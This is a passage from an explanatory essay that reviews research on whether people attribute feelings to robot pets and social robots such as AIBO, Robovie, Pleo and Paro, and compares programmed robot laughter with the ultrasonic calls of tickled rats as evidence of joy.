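| Attempts at reciprocity, such as offering a ball and expecting a response | 683 | 180 |

Children ascribed mental states to each of the toys about equally often, but when a child flinched from a toy, it was almost always AIBO.

Kahn and colleagues argue that these differences are evidence against the children simply pretending with both toys. In their view, the children responded to AIBO much as they might to a live dog. When it stood up or walked towards them, the children flinched as if it might be a threat.

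The children's behaviour shows that they expected AIBO to do things, which is different from believing that it felt anything. Flinching doesn't require that belief, since children also flinch at a jack-in-the-box. AIBO could kick a ball, so it made sense to put one in front of it and say "Kick it!" A child who wanted the stuffed dog to fetch had to hop it across the floor by hand, which the coders counted as animating it. The stuffed dog was also soft enough to throw, while AIBO was hard and full of motors, which may have discouraged children from throwing it with an adult in the room. Affection seems the behaviour most closely tied to caring about a toy's feelings, and the children showed about the same amount to both. To isolate the effect of the display, researchers would need to compare AIBO with something more like it than a stuffed toy, such as the same robot switched off.

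### Older children, and a robot that complains

Children aged seven and over can discuss the difference between a robot and a dog more clearly than younger children can. *What do children make of robot dogs?* (Jarrett, 2009) summarises a study in which Gail Melson and colleagues filmed 72 children aged 7 to 15 playing for 45 minutes with an AIBO and 45 minutes with an Australian shepherd. The children saw the dog as more real and more alive, and older children tended to see AIBO as less real than younger ones did. The children prodded AIBO and picked it up as if it were an object, yet more than 80 per cent talked to it and gave it commands as often as they did with the dog. Nearly half stroked it gently at least once, although its body was hard. They were no more likely to say it was all right to hit AIBO than to hit the dog.

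Across all the moral questions, 76 per cent of the children granted AIBO moral standing, compared with 86 per cent for the dog. The figure for AIBO is much higher than the 12 per cent in the forums, perhaps mainly because the interviewers asked about moral standing. Kahn and colleagues later pointed out a weakness in two of the questions, which asked whether it would be all right to throw AIBO in the garbage or to destroy it. A child could say no because AIBO was expensive, as one might about a computer, without thinking that AIBO would mind.

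To get around this, Kahn and colleagues staged a scene in which a robot objected to its treatment. Ninety children aged 9, 12 or 15 each spent 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot that showed them an aquarium, played a guessing game with them and asked for a hug. An experimenter then interrupted the game and told Robovie to go into the closet. Robovie said that this was unfair, that the experimenter had hurt its feelings and that it was scared of the dark. The experimenter put it in the closet anyway, and the child then had a 50-minute interview.

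The 15-year-olds were the most sceptical:

| Share who said that | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie is intelligent | 93% | 73% | 70% |
| Robovie can be sad | 70% | 73% | 46% |
| Robovie has feelings | 67% | 70% | 43% |
| Robovie could be their friend | 83% | 87% | 60% |
| It was not all right to put Robovie in the closet | 57% | 70% | 37% |

The decline isn't steady, since the 12-year-olds were at least as likely as the 9-year-olds to credit AIBO with each quality except intelligence. With 30 children in each group, the fall in "has feelings" between ages 12 and 15 is a difference of about eight children. But the 15-year-olds also scored significantly lower than the younger children on the combined scales for mental, social and moral questions.

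Most of the children were more willing than the adults in the surveys to believe that a robot had feelings, but Robovie had told them that it did, and a hidden person was operating it. When an interviewer suggested at the end that someone was controlling the robot, 81 per cent of the children rejected the idea. Children who thought there was a mind behind Robovie's remarks were therefore right, except that the mind was the operator's and not the robot's. AIBO has no hidden operator and can't complain in words, so children of the same age would probably attribute less feeling to it than the Robovie figures suggest.

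Sixty per cent of the children said Robovie had feelings, but only 11 per cent said that a person couldn't sell it. A child could sincerely believe both that Robovie has feelings and that a person can sell it, since people buy and sell dogs without doubting that dogs have feelings. Eight children showed the reverse pattern, scoring high on the moral questions but moderate to low on the mental and social ones, which suggests that someone can object to mistreating a robot without being convinced that it has much of a mind.

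### Belief, pretence, habit or a new category

When someone says that a robot is happy, the simplest explanation is that they believe it. This explanation fits some of the children who met Robovie. One of them conceded that it was "just a robot and that's true, but he has like feelings". It is hard to read this as a game, especially in a long interview that pressed children to explain themselves. The explanation fits adult owners much less well. Most owners in the forums described AIBO as a technology, and Donath notes that many liked being able to switch it off when they went on holiday. Someone who thought the robot missed them might hesitate to switch it off, although they could also think of this as putting the robot to sleep.

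Pretence easily explains how children treated the stuffed dog, since even a small child can hold a birthday party for a toy without being confused about what a toy is. According to the University of Washington, where Kahn and Friedman worked, even young children know that AIBO isn't a live dog. Kahn and colleagues doubt that the preschoolers were pretending with AIBO in the same way as with the stuffed dog, partly because they so rarely animated it. But AIBO moves and makes sounds by itself, so we should expect children to animate it rarely whether or not they are pretending. Friedman worried that AIBO might blur the boundary between real and imaginary, because its cues prompt real social responses from children.

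People can also talk about a robot's feelings because it is a convenient way of speaking. Rudaz and Licoppe (2025, *Playing the Robot's Advocate*) recorded visitors talking to Pepper, a humanoid robot, at a science museum in Paris. When a man asked Pepper for a joke and it went on dancing, one bystander explained that it hadn't finished its dance, and another told the man that he was disturbing it. Pepper then told him to say "stop dancing" to make it stop. When he did, Pepper replied that it wasn't dancing, and a bystander joked that it was trolling him.

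In a second exchange, Pepper said "pardon?", which its software makes it say when it detects sound but recognizes no words. The people with a young girl responded by telling her to introduce herself, since the robot had done so. These bystanders described Pepper as having intentions in order to make a joke, keep a conversation going or teach a child to be polite, and they didn't need a settled opinion about its mind to do so. The same could be true of much of what owners write about AIBO, especially in a forum where everyone else talks that way.

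The researchers who studied AIBO favour a more ambitious explanation, that such robots belong to a new category between living and not living. Melson told the World Economic Forum (2017) that technology had given us "these hybrid categories". In the preschool study, Kahn and colleagues compare asking whether AIBO is alive to showing someone an orange object and asking whether it is red or yellow. The best support comes from the Robovie interviews, in which 38 per cent of the children would not call the robot either living or not living, and one called it "half living, half not".

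This may be right about how some children think, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. People also give in-between answers when they are unsure or find a question badly worded. And a child who says that a robot isn't alive but has feelings needn't have invented a new category, since many robots in films are like that. If the category were real and lasting, people should keep using it as they grow up and become more consistent about what belongs in it. Fifteen-year-olds were more sceptical than younger children about Robovie's feelings, which counts somewhat against a lasting category, but nobody has followed the same children over time.

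For most adult owners, a mixture of play and habit on top of real attachment seems the most likely explanation. It accounts for the warm language, the hospital visits and the funerals, and for the low ratings people give robot pets when researchers ask about pain and pleasure. Its main weakness is that those ratings come mostly from people who don't own a robot pet. Asking long-standing AIBO owners the same questions would test the explanation much better than another count of forum messages.

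## What the display adds: experiments with Pleo and Paro

Preschoolers ascribed mental states to a stuffed dog about as often as to AIBO, so a toy's shape may account for much of the response that people attribute to its behaviour. Researchers usually test this with a *plush control*, a soft toy or the same robot switched off. Several experiments with Paro, the robot seal, have used one. The best-known experiments with Pleo, the toy dinosaur, did not, and they provide more evidence about how people react when a robot seems to suffer than when it seems pleased.

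### Kindness and cruelty to a toy dinosaur

In *An Experimental Study on Emotional Reactions Towards a Robot*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues (2013) showed people a video of someone treating Pleo kindly and another of someone torturing it. Some viewers had played with a Pleo for ten minutes beforehand, and the rest had never seen one. According to Scientific American's *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots*, 40 volunteers took part, and Pleo purred and babbled happily in the friendly video but cried and made choking noises in the cruel one.

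The cruel video left people more physiologically aroused, as measured by skin conductance, which rises with sweating. They also reported more negative and fewer positive feelings after it, and expressed concern for the robot. Having played with Pleo made no difference.

These results don't show how much Pleo's own behaviour contributed, because the videos differed in both what the person did and how the robot responded. Watching someone torture a toy animal might be unpleasant even if the toy lay still. There was also no neutral video, so the study can't show whether the purring gave anyone pleasure. Viewers may have felt better after the friendly video only because nothing bad happened in it.

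In a 2014 brain-imaging study by the same group, fourteen people watched someone treat a person, Pleo or a box either affectionately or violently. The person wore green and the box was green, to match the robot. When the treatment was affectionate, the person and the robot produced similar activity in brain areas linked to emotion. When it was violent, the person produced more activity than the robot in the right putamen. Cross, Riddoch and colleagues (2019), in *A neurocognitive investigation of the impact of socialising with a robot*, describe the right putamen as a region involved in processing emotion, and add that people reacted less strongly to the robot than to a human in pain.

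The similar response to affection is the study's most relevant finding about delight, but it is weak evidence because a study of only 14 people could easily have missed a real difference. The box was a useful comparison because it received the same treatment and couldn't react. But it also wasn't cute, so comparing it with Pleo doesn't separate the effect of looking like a baby dinosaur from the effect of purring as if happy.

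Marieke Wieringa, a doctoral student at Radboud University in the Netherlands, used a design that separates the two better. In one of her tests, people shook a robot that either showed signs of pain, such as pitiful noises, or did not. They felt guiltier when the robot seemed to be in pain, according to Heise's *Study: Can humans feel compassion for robots?* Everyone did the same thing to the robot, so the display must have made the difference. A delight display may not have an effect of similar size, since people may care more about avoiding harm than about causing pleasure.

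### When the robot seems to enjoy it

Cross and colleagues used videos of apparent pleasure as well as apparent pain. Their robot was Cozmo, which is palm-sized and has a small screen for a face and forklift-like arms. Its software has values such as frustration and satisfaction, which rise and fall with events and set how strongly it reacts. In the videos, wires ran to Cozmo's head and a red light came on, as if it were receiving an electric current. In one of the pain clips, it rolled rapidly backwards with its eyes tilted down and its arms raised. In one of the pleasure clips, it giggled, tilted its eyes up and raised its arms slightly several times. An actress performed matching reactions.

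In pilot tests, people rated each clip from −5 (most painful) to 5 (most pleasant). The median ratings were:

| | Extreme pain | Mild pain | Mild pleasure | Extreme pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cozmo | −3.25 | −1.5 | 0.375 | 2.55 |
| Actress | −4.75 | −3.25 | 3.13 | 4.38 |

People could barely detect Cozmo's mild pleasure, though its mild pain was fairly clear to them. Reachy Mini's quieter kinds of happiness were also hard to read. If this is true of most robots, experiments on apparent suffering will tend to overstate how strongly people respond to a robot's emotions in general.

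The main experiment tested whether getting to know the robot makes people respond to it more as they would to a person. Twenty-six students had their brains scanned while they watched the clips, then took a Cozmo home for five days and were told to play with it for at least half an hour a day before a second scan. Cross and colleagues relied on *repetition suppression*, the tendency of a brain region to respond less when it has just processed something similar. If people process a robot's pain much as they do a person's, seeing the actress in pain should weaken the response to seeing Cozmo in pain immediately afterwards. They expected this effect to grow after the five days, but neither the effect nor the response to the robot's pain increased.

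People did not become noticeably more sympathetic after ten minutes with Pleo or five days with Cozmo, though a bond might take longer to form. Longer contact can also make people lose interest. *How do you play with a robotic toy animal?* (Fernaeus, Håkansson and colleagues, 2010) followed six families who kept a Pleo at home for two to ten months. Their interest faded, and by their accounts, living with the robot fell well short of what they had hoped for when they asked to borrow one. They expected it to work like a toy but kept comparing it with real pets, a hard standard for a robotic dinosaur to meet. The study had no comparison families with a switched-off Pleo, so we can't tell whether these families tired of its displays or of the toy as a whole.

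### The seal with its motors off

The largest test of what a robot's active behaviour adds took place in 28 care homes in and around Brisbane, Australia, in 2014 and 2015. Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*, studied 415 residents with dementia. They assigned whole homes at random to one of three arms, so that residents in one arm would not come across the activities of another:

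- 138 residents received an ordinary, working Paro.
- 140 received a Paro with its robotic functions disabled.
- 137 received their usual care and no seal.

In both groups given a seal, a research assistant brought it to each resident for 15 minutes, three times a week for ten weeks, introduced it with a fixed script, and then left. In earlier studies someone had stayed to encourage the resident, which made it hard to know whether any benefit came from Paro or from that person's company.

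The researchers filmed the residents during some of the sessions and for 15 minutes beforehand, and coded how long each person showed pleasure, anger, agitation and various kinds of engagement. Each person's score was the change from before the session to during it. For usual care, they filmed an ordinary half-hour of the afternoon. The average changes for looking at the seal and for pleasure were:

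| | Week 1 | Week 5 | Week 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking, working Paro | 27.9 | 21.7 | 20.8 |
| Looking, disabled Paro | 14.1 | 10.8 | 8.5 |
| Pleasure, working Paro | 6.2 | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| Pleasure, disabled Paro | 0.7 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Pleasure, usual care | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Residents looked at the working seal much more than at the disabled one, and the difference lasted throughout the trial. In the main analysis, Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores, was 0.61. Moyle and colleagues count 0.2 as small and 0.6 as medium. Residents also talked more with the working seal, but this difference was smaller (0.29). The researchers found no significant difference in positive behaviour towards the seal or in using it to engage with other people.

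In the first week, the working seal gave people more pleasure than the disabled one (d = 0.59). By week 5 the gap was much smaller and no longer significant, as pleasure had fallen with the working seal and risen with the disabled one. Moyle and colleagues suspect that the early effect was largely novelty. People kept watching the working seal even after it had stopped giving them measurably more pleasure than the disabled one.

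### How much of the benefit came from the behaviour

In the main analysis, the working seal did better than usual care on pleasure and observed agitation, though both effects were small. The disabled seal didn't do significantly better than usual care on either measure. These results don't establish that Paro's behaviour made the difference, because the gap between the working and disabled seals wasn't significant on either measure.

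With three arms, the total benefit splits into two parts:

working Paro − usual care = (disabled Paro − usual care) + (working Paro − disabled Paro)

The first part is the effect of a soft, seal-shaped object and the visit from the person carrying it. The second is the added effect of the active behaviour. For pleasure, the estimates are 1.12 ≈ 0.32 + 0.79 (the slight mismatch is from rounding). For the reduction in agitation, they are 3.33 = 2.05 + 1.28. Taken at face value, the behaviour accounted for about 70 per cent of the extra pleasure but only about 40 per cent of the reduction in agitation.

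These shares are very uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the behaviour's contribution runs from −0.15 to 1.74 for pleasure and from −1.66 to 4.21 for agitation. On this evidence, the behaviour could have added nothing to either, or it could account for the entire benefit. Care staff also filled in a standard agitation questionnaire, which showed no difference between any of the arms, though many staff left it incomplete.

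Even the clear result, that residents looked more at the working seal, may have little to do with its apparent happiness, since most people will look at something that moves and makes noises. The working Paro differed from the disabled one in its movement, sounds, responses to touch and apparent contentment. The trial didn't include a third seal that could isolate the effect of apparent contentment, such as one that moved and cried just as much without seeming pleased, or one whose happy cries didn't depend on how people treated it.

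The coding is also open to some doubt. Coders could see in the videos whether the seal was moving, and each research assistant worked with only one study arm, so a difference between assistants could look like a difference between seals. Moyle and colleagues found that their coders agreed very closely, which makes this less of a worry.

The working seal also had a possible drawback. Residents showed more anger in its sessions than under usual care in weeks 1 and 5, and more than with the disabled seal in week 5. The researchers reviewed the videos and found that a small group of residents accounted for the extra anger, and that they weren't angry at the seal. Some didn't like having their activity interrupted, some objected to other residents handling Paro, and some were upset when the assistant took it away, which arguably shows that they liked it.

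Moyle and colleagues concluded that a soft toy may be an effective choice when money is short. Some smaller studies had reported promising results for Paro compared with a stuffed toy, including Takayanagi, Kirita and Shibata's *Comparison of Verbal and Emotional Responses of Elderly People with Mild/Moderate Dementia* (2014), which Paro's designer co-wrote. Takayanagi and colleagues warn in that paper of observer bias in research with people who have dementia.

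### Holding a seal while something hurts

Geva, Hermoni and Levy-Tzedek (2022), in *Interaction Matters*, ran a similar comparison with 60 healthy adults, most of them in their mid-twenties. Each person first rated the pain from a heated probe on the forearm at two temperatures, set individually to feel mildly and strongly painful. Everyone then spent five minutes getting to know Paro and repeated the heat test with one hand resting on it. Paro was on for half of them and off for the other half, who were not told that it was a robot.

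Mild pain fell by 1.3 points out of 10 with the active seal and by 0.2 with the inactive one. This time the researchers compared the two changes directly and found a significant difference, so the active behaviour seems to have helped with mild pain. Strong pain fell by a similar amount in both groups. A moving, crying seal might distract people from mild pain but not from strong pain.

The soft object may have caused the fall in strong pain, but people may also have minded the heat less the second time, and this experiment had no group without a seal to check against. An earlier experiment by the same team, *Touching the social robot PARO reduces pain perception and salivary oxytocin levels*, included people who never met Paro. Pain fell more in those who met it than in those who didn't, and most in those who touched it.

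The title of the 2022 paper also refers to a stronger effect on stress, but the evidence for that is weaker. Stress fell significantly in the group with the active seal, from 2.9 to 1.8, but not in the other group, where it went from 2.5 to 2.3. However, the difference between the two changes wasn't significant, which was also the problem with the pleasure result in the Brisbane trial.

Participants didn't find the active seal nicer to touch. They rated its pleasantness 7.0 out of 10 on average, against 7.8 for the inactive one, and the difference just missed significance. With the inactive seal, those who enjoyed the touch most had a larger drop in strong pain than the rest (1.8 points against 0.4). The researchers found no such difference with the active seal. Soft fur may matter most when the seal isn't doing anything else, but with about 15 people in each subgroup, this is only a guess.

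### What newer trials and reviews add

The newest Paro trial, *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* (Inoue, Kono and colleagues, 2026), has no plush control. Kaoru Inoue, an occupational therapy researcher and not the Inoue who worked on ERICA, led the trial in six Japanese group homes for people with dementia. Staff put Paro on a table in the common room for an hour at a time, either once or three times a week for a month, and invited residents to play with it. Shibata, Paro's designer, is a co-author.

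Staff in the homes with three sessions a week came to find residents' symptoms significantly less burdensome than staff in the other homes did. Symptom severity also improved more in those homes, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.068). Because the pandemic ended the trial early, the analysis included 85 people instead of the planned 147 and could easily have missed a real effect.

Average severity scores also differed at the start, at 5.4 in the homes with frequent sessions and 8.5 in the others. The care workers who rated the residents presumably knew how often sessions took place, and may have expected more sessions to help. Even if the benefit is real, residents who had more time with Paro's behaviour also had more time with its fur, so the trial can't separate their effects. The researchers didn't include a group without Paro because they considered Paro's effectiveness already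 well supported.

Two recent *meta-analyses*, which combine the results of many trials into one estimate, disagree about whether robots reduce agitation. *Intelligent Robot Interventions for People With Dementia* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that robots, including Paro, significantly reduced agitation and anxiety. *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* (Kim and Jeon, 2026), which also covered children and other patients, found no significant effect on agitation and concluded that the evidence doesn't yet support using care robots routinely.

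On agitation, the disagreement is smaller than it sounds:

| | Trials | Reduction in agitation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | 4 | 0.36 | 0.17 to 0.56 |
| Kim and Jeon | 4 | 0.32 | −0.07 to 0.71 |

The estimates are almost the same, but Kim and Jeon's interval is twice as wide, partly because they allowed the effect to vary between trials and used a correction that gives wider intervals when there are few trials. Fan and colleagues saw no sign that the results varied between trials, so they assumed a single true effect. With only four trials, Kim and Jeon's more cautious method seems better. The reviews aren't independent, since both estimates draw on the Brisbane trial.

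They differ more on neuropsychiatric symptoms, a broad category that includes delusions, apathy and irritability. Fan and colleagues found almost no effect (0.09). Kim and Jeon found an effect of 0.44, the only significant result among their seven outcomes. When they left out each of the six trials in turn, the effect lost significance in five of the six cases.

Other reviews also report mixed results. *Systematic review of the efficacy of pharmacological and non-pharmacological interventions* (2026) found seven studies of robots and quality of life in dementia. Two of them showed a significant improvement, but in another trial quality of life fell in the Paro group. *Pharmacological and Non-Pharmacological Interventions to Improve Sleep in People with Cognitive Impairment* (2025) found four trials of Paro, and sleep at night improved in only one.

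Hardly any of this evidence shows what the display contributes. Fan and colleagues included only trials that compared a robot with usual care. Kim and Jeon also accepted plush toys and switched-off robots as controls, but combined them with usual care, reading sessions and waiting lists. *From Social Robotics to Ecological Cognitive Care* (2025), a review of sixteen earlier reviews, reports that the comparison was consistently with usual care. A robot can beat usual care because it moves, because it is soft or because someone brought it, and more trials of this kind won't show which.

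### Enjoying the robot, feeling for it and believing it is happy

When people say that Paro "works" or that viewers "empathised" with Pleo, they may mean that the user enjoys the robot, that the user feels for it (as when someone is sorry to see it hurt or glad to see it petted), or that the user believes it is enjoying itself. Only the last involves attributing pleasure to the robot, and it can be absent when the others are present. People enjoy a warm bath without believing that the bath feels pleasure, and they cry over cartoon characters they know are drawings.

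The studies measured these outcomes:

| Study | What the researchers recorded | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues | Arousal, the viewer's own feelings and concern for Pleo | Mainly feeling for the robot |
| Wieringa | Guilt after shaking the robot | Feeling for the robot |
| Cross and colleagues | Brain responses to Cozmo's apparent pain and pleasure | Feeling for the robot, indirectly |
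| Fernaeus and colleagues | Families' accounts of living with Pleo | Enjoying the robot |
| Moyle and colleagues | Pleasure, engagement and agitation on video | Enjoying the robot, plus symptoms |
| Geva and colleagues | Pain, stress and how pleasant Paro was | Enjoying the robot, plus pain relief |
| Kaoru Inoue and colleagues | Symptoms and the burden on staff | None of the three |

None of these studies tested whether people believed the robot was enjoying itself. The ratings of Cozmo's clips show only how people read its reactions. Geva and colleagues asked people with the active seal whether they felt they could communicate with it, and the average answer was 4.2 out of 10. But someone might feel able to communicate with a voice assistant too, without believing that it enjoys anything.

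The word "delight" can blur the difference between people enjoying a robot and people thinking the robot is enjoying itself. Ohno, Zeid and Hung (2025) watched ten residents of a Canadian care home in group sessions with Paro and report in *A Seal That Heals* that it "brought delight". This means that the residents were delighted, but it doesn't tell us whether any of them thought Paro was delighted. The study also had no control group, so a stuffed seal might have delighted them too.

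Many residents in the Brisbane trial could not have reliably said what they believed about the seal's inner life. Their average score on a test of mental ability was about 7 out of 30, low enough to suggest severe impairment. This is presumably one reason researchers in this field film faces instead of asking questions. Healthy adults could answer easily, though. Geva and colleagues had one group stroke an active Paro and another stroke an inactive one, and could simply have asked both groups whether the seal liked it.

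## Why a programmed laugh is weaker evidence of joy than a tickled rat's calls

Asking people whether Paro, the robot seal, likes being stroked would only tell us what those people think. How much we can learn about the robot itself from its cry depends mostly on why it cries.

The android ERICA is a convenient example because its developers have published how its software determines when to laugh. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that ERICA feels amusement, or odds of 1 to 99. A man sitting opposite ERICA laughs, and it laughs back.

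The software would answer about 41 in every 100 laughs like those in its training recordings. It picks them by their sound, and it would pick the same ones whether ERICA was amused or felt nothing. So:

likelihood ratio = 0.41 ÷ 0.41 = 1

The odds stay at 1 to 99, a probability of 1 per cent. The argument doesn't settle where to start, and someone who started at 20 per cent should stay at 20. The laugh isn't evidence against a feeling either. When ERICA stays silent, the ratio is 0.59 ÷ 0.59, which is also 1.

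More laughs don't help, because each is equally likely whether or not the robot is amused, and so multiplies the odds of amusement by 1. After ten laughs in one conversation, a person who wrongly treated each as independent evidence, twice as likely from an amused robot, would go from 1 per cent to about 91 per cent confident that the robot was amused.

The true ratio might differ slightly from 1 if the published description leaves something out. If amusement somehow made ERICA laugh more often than its program specifies, engineers could find the extra laughs by comparing recordings with the program's calculations. A more serious possibility is that running this kind of software produces a feeling. Investigating that would mean examining the software, because someone who already knows what the program does learns nothing more about the feeling from hearing the laugh. Similarly, AIBO's wag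 shows at most that certain variables have reached the values its designers chose.

### What someone who doesn't know the design should think

A visitor who meets ERICA without knowing that anyone programmed it to laugh might reasonably think that something capable of amusement would laugh at this point half the time, and that a machine without feelings would do so only 5 per cent of the time, since most machines never laugh. With these invented numbers, the laugh is 10 times as likely if ERICA is capable of amusement, so hearing it raises the visitor's estimate of that possibility from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent.

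If an engineer explains that the robot is programmed to laugh when other people laugh, the visitor should raise the 5 per cent to match the 50 and go back to 1 per cent, because the visitor now knows that an unfeeling machine would have laughed too. Both conclusions were sensible given what the visitor knew at the time, so people who see joy in a robot aren't necessarily reasoning badly and may just know less about how it works.

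Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics who studies sentience (the capacity to have feelings), worries about how many people will be in that position. In Undark's *The Ethical Puzzle of Sentient AI* (2023), he recalls Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who became convinced that a system he was working on was sentient. Lemoine was an expert and the system produced only text, so Birch asks what will happen when inexperienced users meet an AI system that controls a human face and voice. An android that laughs along is roughly that case. Lemoine's example also suggests that knowing in general how a system works doesn't help much unless people apply that knowledge to the behaviour they see.

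### Rats that chirp when someone tickles them

Rats can't say what they feel, but their calls can still be much better evidence of joy than ERICA's laugh. In the late 1990s, Jaak Panksepp and Jeffrey Burgdorf began tickling young rats and listening with a bat detector, which picks up sounds too high for people to hear. The rats gave short chirps at around 50 kilohertz, which young rats also make when they play-fight. Rats in distress make a longer, lower call at about 22 kilohertz.

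*Laughing Rats?* (Panksepp and Burgdorf, 2010), a reprint of a 1999 chapter, includes the report that *Nature* rejected in 1997. One reviewer was enthusiastic, but another called it an interesting idea with "some rather bad experiments" and doubted that even better experiments would convince everybody.

In the early experiments, rats chirped most when the experimenter rolled them over and tickled their whole body, less when tickled on the front of the back, even less when tickled on the rear, and least when nobody touched them. The person counting the chirps didn't know which treatment a rat was getting. Young males averaged 48 chirps in 15 seconds of tickling, compared with 15 for males aged seven to nine months. Holding a rat by the scruff or the tail strongly inhibited the calls.

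The rats also learned to chirp before being tickled. In another experiment, a coffee-scented hand followed each rat for 15 seconds before tickling it, and within the first session the rats chirped more and more at the hand during those 15 seconds. Some of this was general excitement, because rats that met the hand and the tickling at separate times also chirped more than untickled ones, though without the same steady rise.

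None of this distinguishes the rat from ERICA yet, because a machine could also chirp when someone rubs its belly and could easily learn that the smell of coffee comes before the rub. The calls became stronger evidence of joy through experiments that measured something other than calling.

### Seeking tickling out and working for it

If tickling is pleasant, rats should want more of it. Panksepp and Burgdorf put young rats in one corner of a box and a hand in the opposite corner, and tickled each rat for 15 seconds when it came within two inches of the hand. The rats took an average of 19.2 seconds to get that close on the first trial and 6.9 seconds on the fifth.

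Burgdorf and Panksepp (2001), in *Tickling induces reward in adolescent rats*, found that rats would also perform a task to get tickled and came to prefer the place where they were tickled. Panksepp and Burgdorf (2000), in *50-kHz chirping (laughter?) in response to conditioned and unconditioned tickle-induced reward*, reported that rats living alone, which presumably miss company, call much more than rats in groups and learn tasks for tickling faster. When the researchers swapped the living arrangements, the rats' calling gradually changed to match.

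Tickling seems to satisfy the same appetite as play. After 15 minutes of tickling, pairs of young rats played with each other less than usual. Tiredness or touch alone might have explained this, so the researchers held other rats snugly in a foam pillow attached to a vibrator. Those rats played as much as usual afterwards.

Rats like hearing the calls as well. *Laughing Rats Are Optimistic* summarises experiments in which rats found recordings of the calls rewarding, and rats in another study preferred to press a lever for a stranger's calls over those of a rat they knew. These findings are weaker evidence of joy than they might seem, because listeners can enjoy a sound, such as a recorded laugh, without learning anything true about whoever made it.

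### Frightened rats

A call that expresses enjoyment should become rarer when the animal is afraid, even if the tickling stays the same. Panksepp and Burgdorf tested this with ten rats that were used to tickling. Changing the light from dim to bright reduced the calls significantly, and mixing 30 milligrams of cat fur into the bedding reduced them further. Mild hunger, which is unpleasant but not frightening, if anything, increased the calls slightly.

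Shimpei Ishiyama and Michael Brecht repeated the test in 2016 while recording from the rats' brains, in a paper that Science in the Classroom annotated as *If you give a rat a tickle*. Their rats gave about 4.5 calls a second during belly tickling and 2.6 during gentle touch. On a raised platform under bright light, the same tickling produced far fewer calls, and nerve cells that had fired faster during tickling tended to fire more slowly.

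The cells were in the part of the cortex that handles touch on the trunk. About 77 per cent of them fired faster during tickling than in the breaks between. About 80 per cent did so while the rat chased the experimenter's hand, even though the hand wasn't touching it, and cells that responded strongly to tickling tended to respond strongly to the chase too. This is good evidence of a link between tickling and play, but the recordings came from only a handful of rats, and not from the circuits researchers usually associate with reward.

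Other work connects tickling to those circuits. Hori, Shimoju and colleagues (2013) state their finding in their title, *Tickling increases dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens*. The nucleus accumbens is part of the brain's reward system, and dopamine is one of the chemicals that system uses. According to *The extraordinary enigma of ordinary tickle behavior*, tickling with laughter also activates the nucleus accumbens in people, as well as other reward and midbrain areas. Researchers still know very little about how tickling works in the brain, according to the same review.

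### How closely the calls track what a rat likes

Most of these experiments compare rats as a group with and without tickling. In *Rat 50 kHz calls reflect graded tickling-induced positive emotion*, Hinchcliffe, Mendl and Robinson (2020) asked whether the rats that call most when tickled also enjoy it most.

The researchers needed a measure of enjoyment that did not depend on the rats' calls. On separate occasions, sixteen male rats learned to dig for food in two materials, one just after 30 seconds of tickling and the other after a control procedure. Later, each rat could choose between the two. An animal in a good mood is thought to remember an experience as better than it was, so a rat that had enjoyed the tickling should prefer the material paired with it. Earlier experiments had shown that drugs and changes in the animals' surroundings shift this preference in the expected direction,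 and that larger drug doses shift it more.

On average the rats favoured the tickling material, and the more a rat had called during tickling, the stronger its preference (a correlation of 0.89). With only 16 rats, the true correlation could well be lower, but probably not below about 0.7, which would still be high.

In contrast, how fast a rat approached the hand didn't correlate significantly with either its calling or its choice. This fits poorly with earlier work that relied on approach, such as Burgdorf (2007), which reported that call rates consistently correlated with how hard rats worked to reach the hand. Approach may be a fairly imprecise measure, since a rat may hurry to a hand for several reasons. The choice test seems better, because a rat has no obvious reason to dig in one material over another except what it remembers.

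Some rats don't like tickling much, and they call less. Bombail, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Crying With Laughter*, suggest adapting the technique to each rat. A laboratory that wanted to improve rats' lives by tickling them could use their call rates to identify the ones not to tickle.

### Doubts about calling it joy

Panksepp and Burgdorf concluded that rats laugh, but they also noted that the chirp could instead be a signal, found only in rodents, of readiness for social contact. In a later paper, they gave a dozen reasons for comparing the chirps to human laughter but still called the comparison a working hypothesis (*"Laughing" rats and the evolutionary antecedents of human joy?* (2003)).

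Rats also make these calls when they are not playing. *Rat 50 kHz Trill Calls Are Tied to the Expectation* reports that rats call in a chamber where they have previously received amphetamine, more so after larger doses, and when they expect electrical stimulation of the brain's reward centres. Food cues can also trigger the calls. The call may therefore have more to do with wanting something than with enjoying it, and although the two usually go together, they don't always. The choice test somewhat favours enjoyment, since it reflects how the rat remembers a past experience.

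Ishiyama and Brecht found that passing a small current into the deep layers of the touch cortex made rats call within a tenth of a second, with nobody touching them. Such a call would be poor evidence of joy, because we know the current caused it. Similarly, some neurological disorders cause fits of laughter that the patient usually finds distressing. The likelihood argument therefore applies beyond machines, since the ratio for a call also falls towards 1 when the rat has a live electrode in its cortex.

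The quality of the research is uneven. LaFollette, O'Haire and colleagues (2017), in *Rat tickling*, reviewed 56 experiments from 32 articles. Only 22 compared tickling with something else, such as stroking or minimal handling. In those experiments, tickled rats generally made more 50-kilohertz calls and showed more approach behaviour and less anxiety, but the researchers reported too little about how they had guarded against bias. Some of the brain evidence also doesn't fit, since a chemical marker of recent nerve-cell activity did not increase in rats' reward regions after tickling.

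Even if every result held up, the experiments would mainly show that rats value tickling and that their calls track how much. This wouldn't prove that rats feel anything, because a brain might in principle assign value to events without any experience. Panksepp and Burgdorf use biology to argue that the rats do feel something. They think raw emotion comes from deep brain structures that all mammals share, and we know from people's own reports that such structures are involved in human pleasure.

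A tickled rat's calls are good evidence that the rat values what is happening. They are weaker evidence, though probably still some evidence, that it is feeling pleasure. How much weaker depends on how far one trusts the comparison between rat brains and ours.

### What a robot would have to show

The rat experiments can be turned into tests for a robot:

| What the rats did | What a robot would have to do |
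|---|---|
| Ran to the hand that tickled them, faster with practice | Seek out whatever makes it laugh |
| Worked for tickling | Give up something it usually protects, such as battery charge, to get more |
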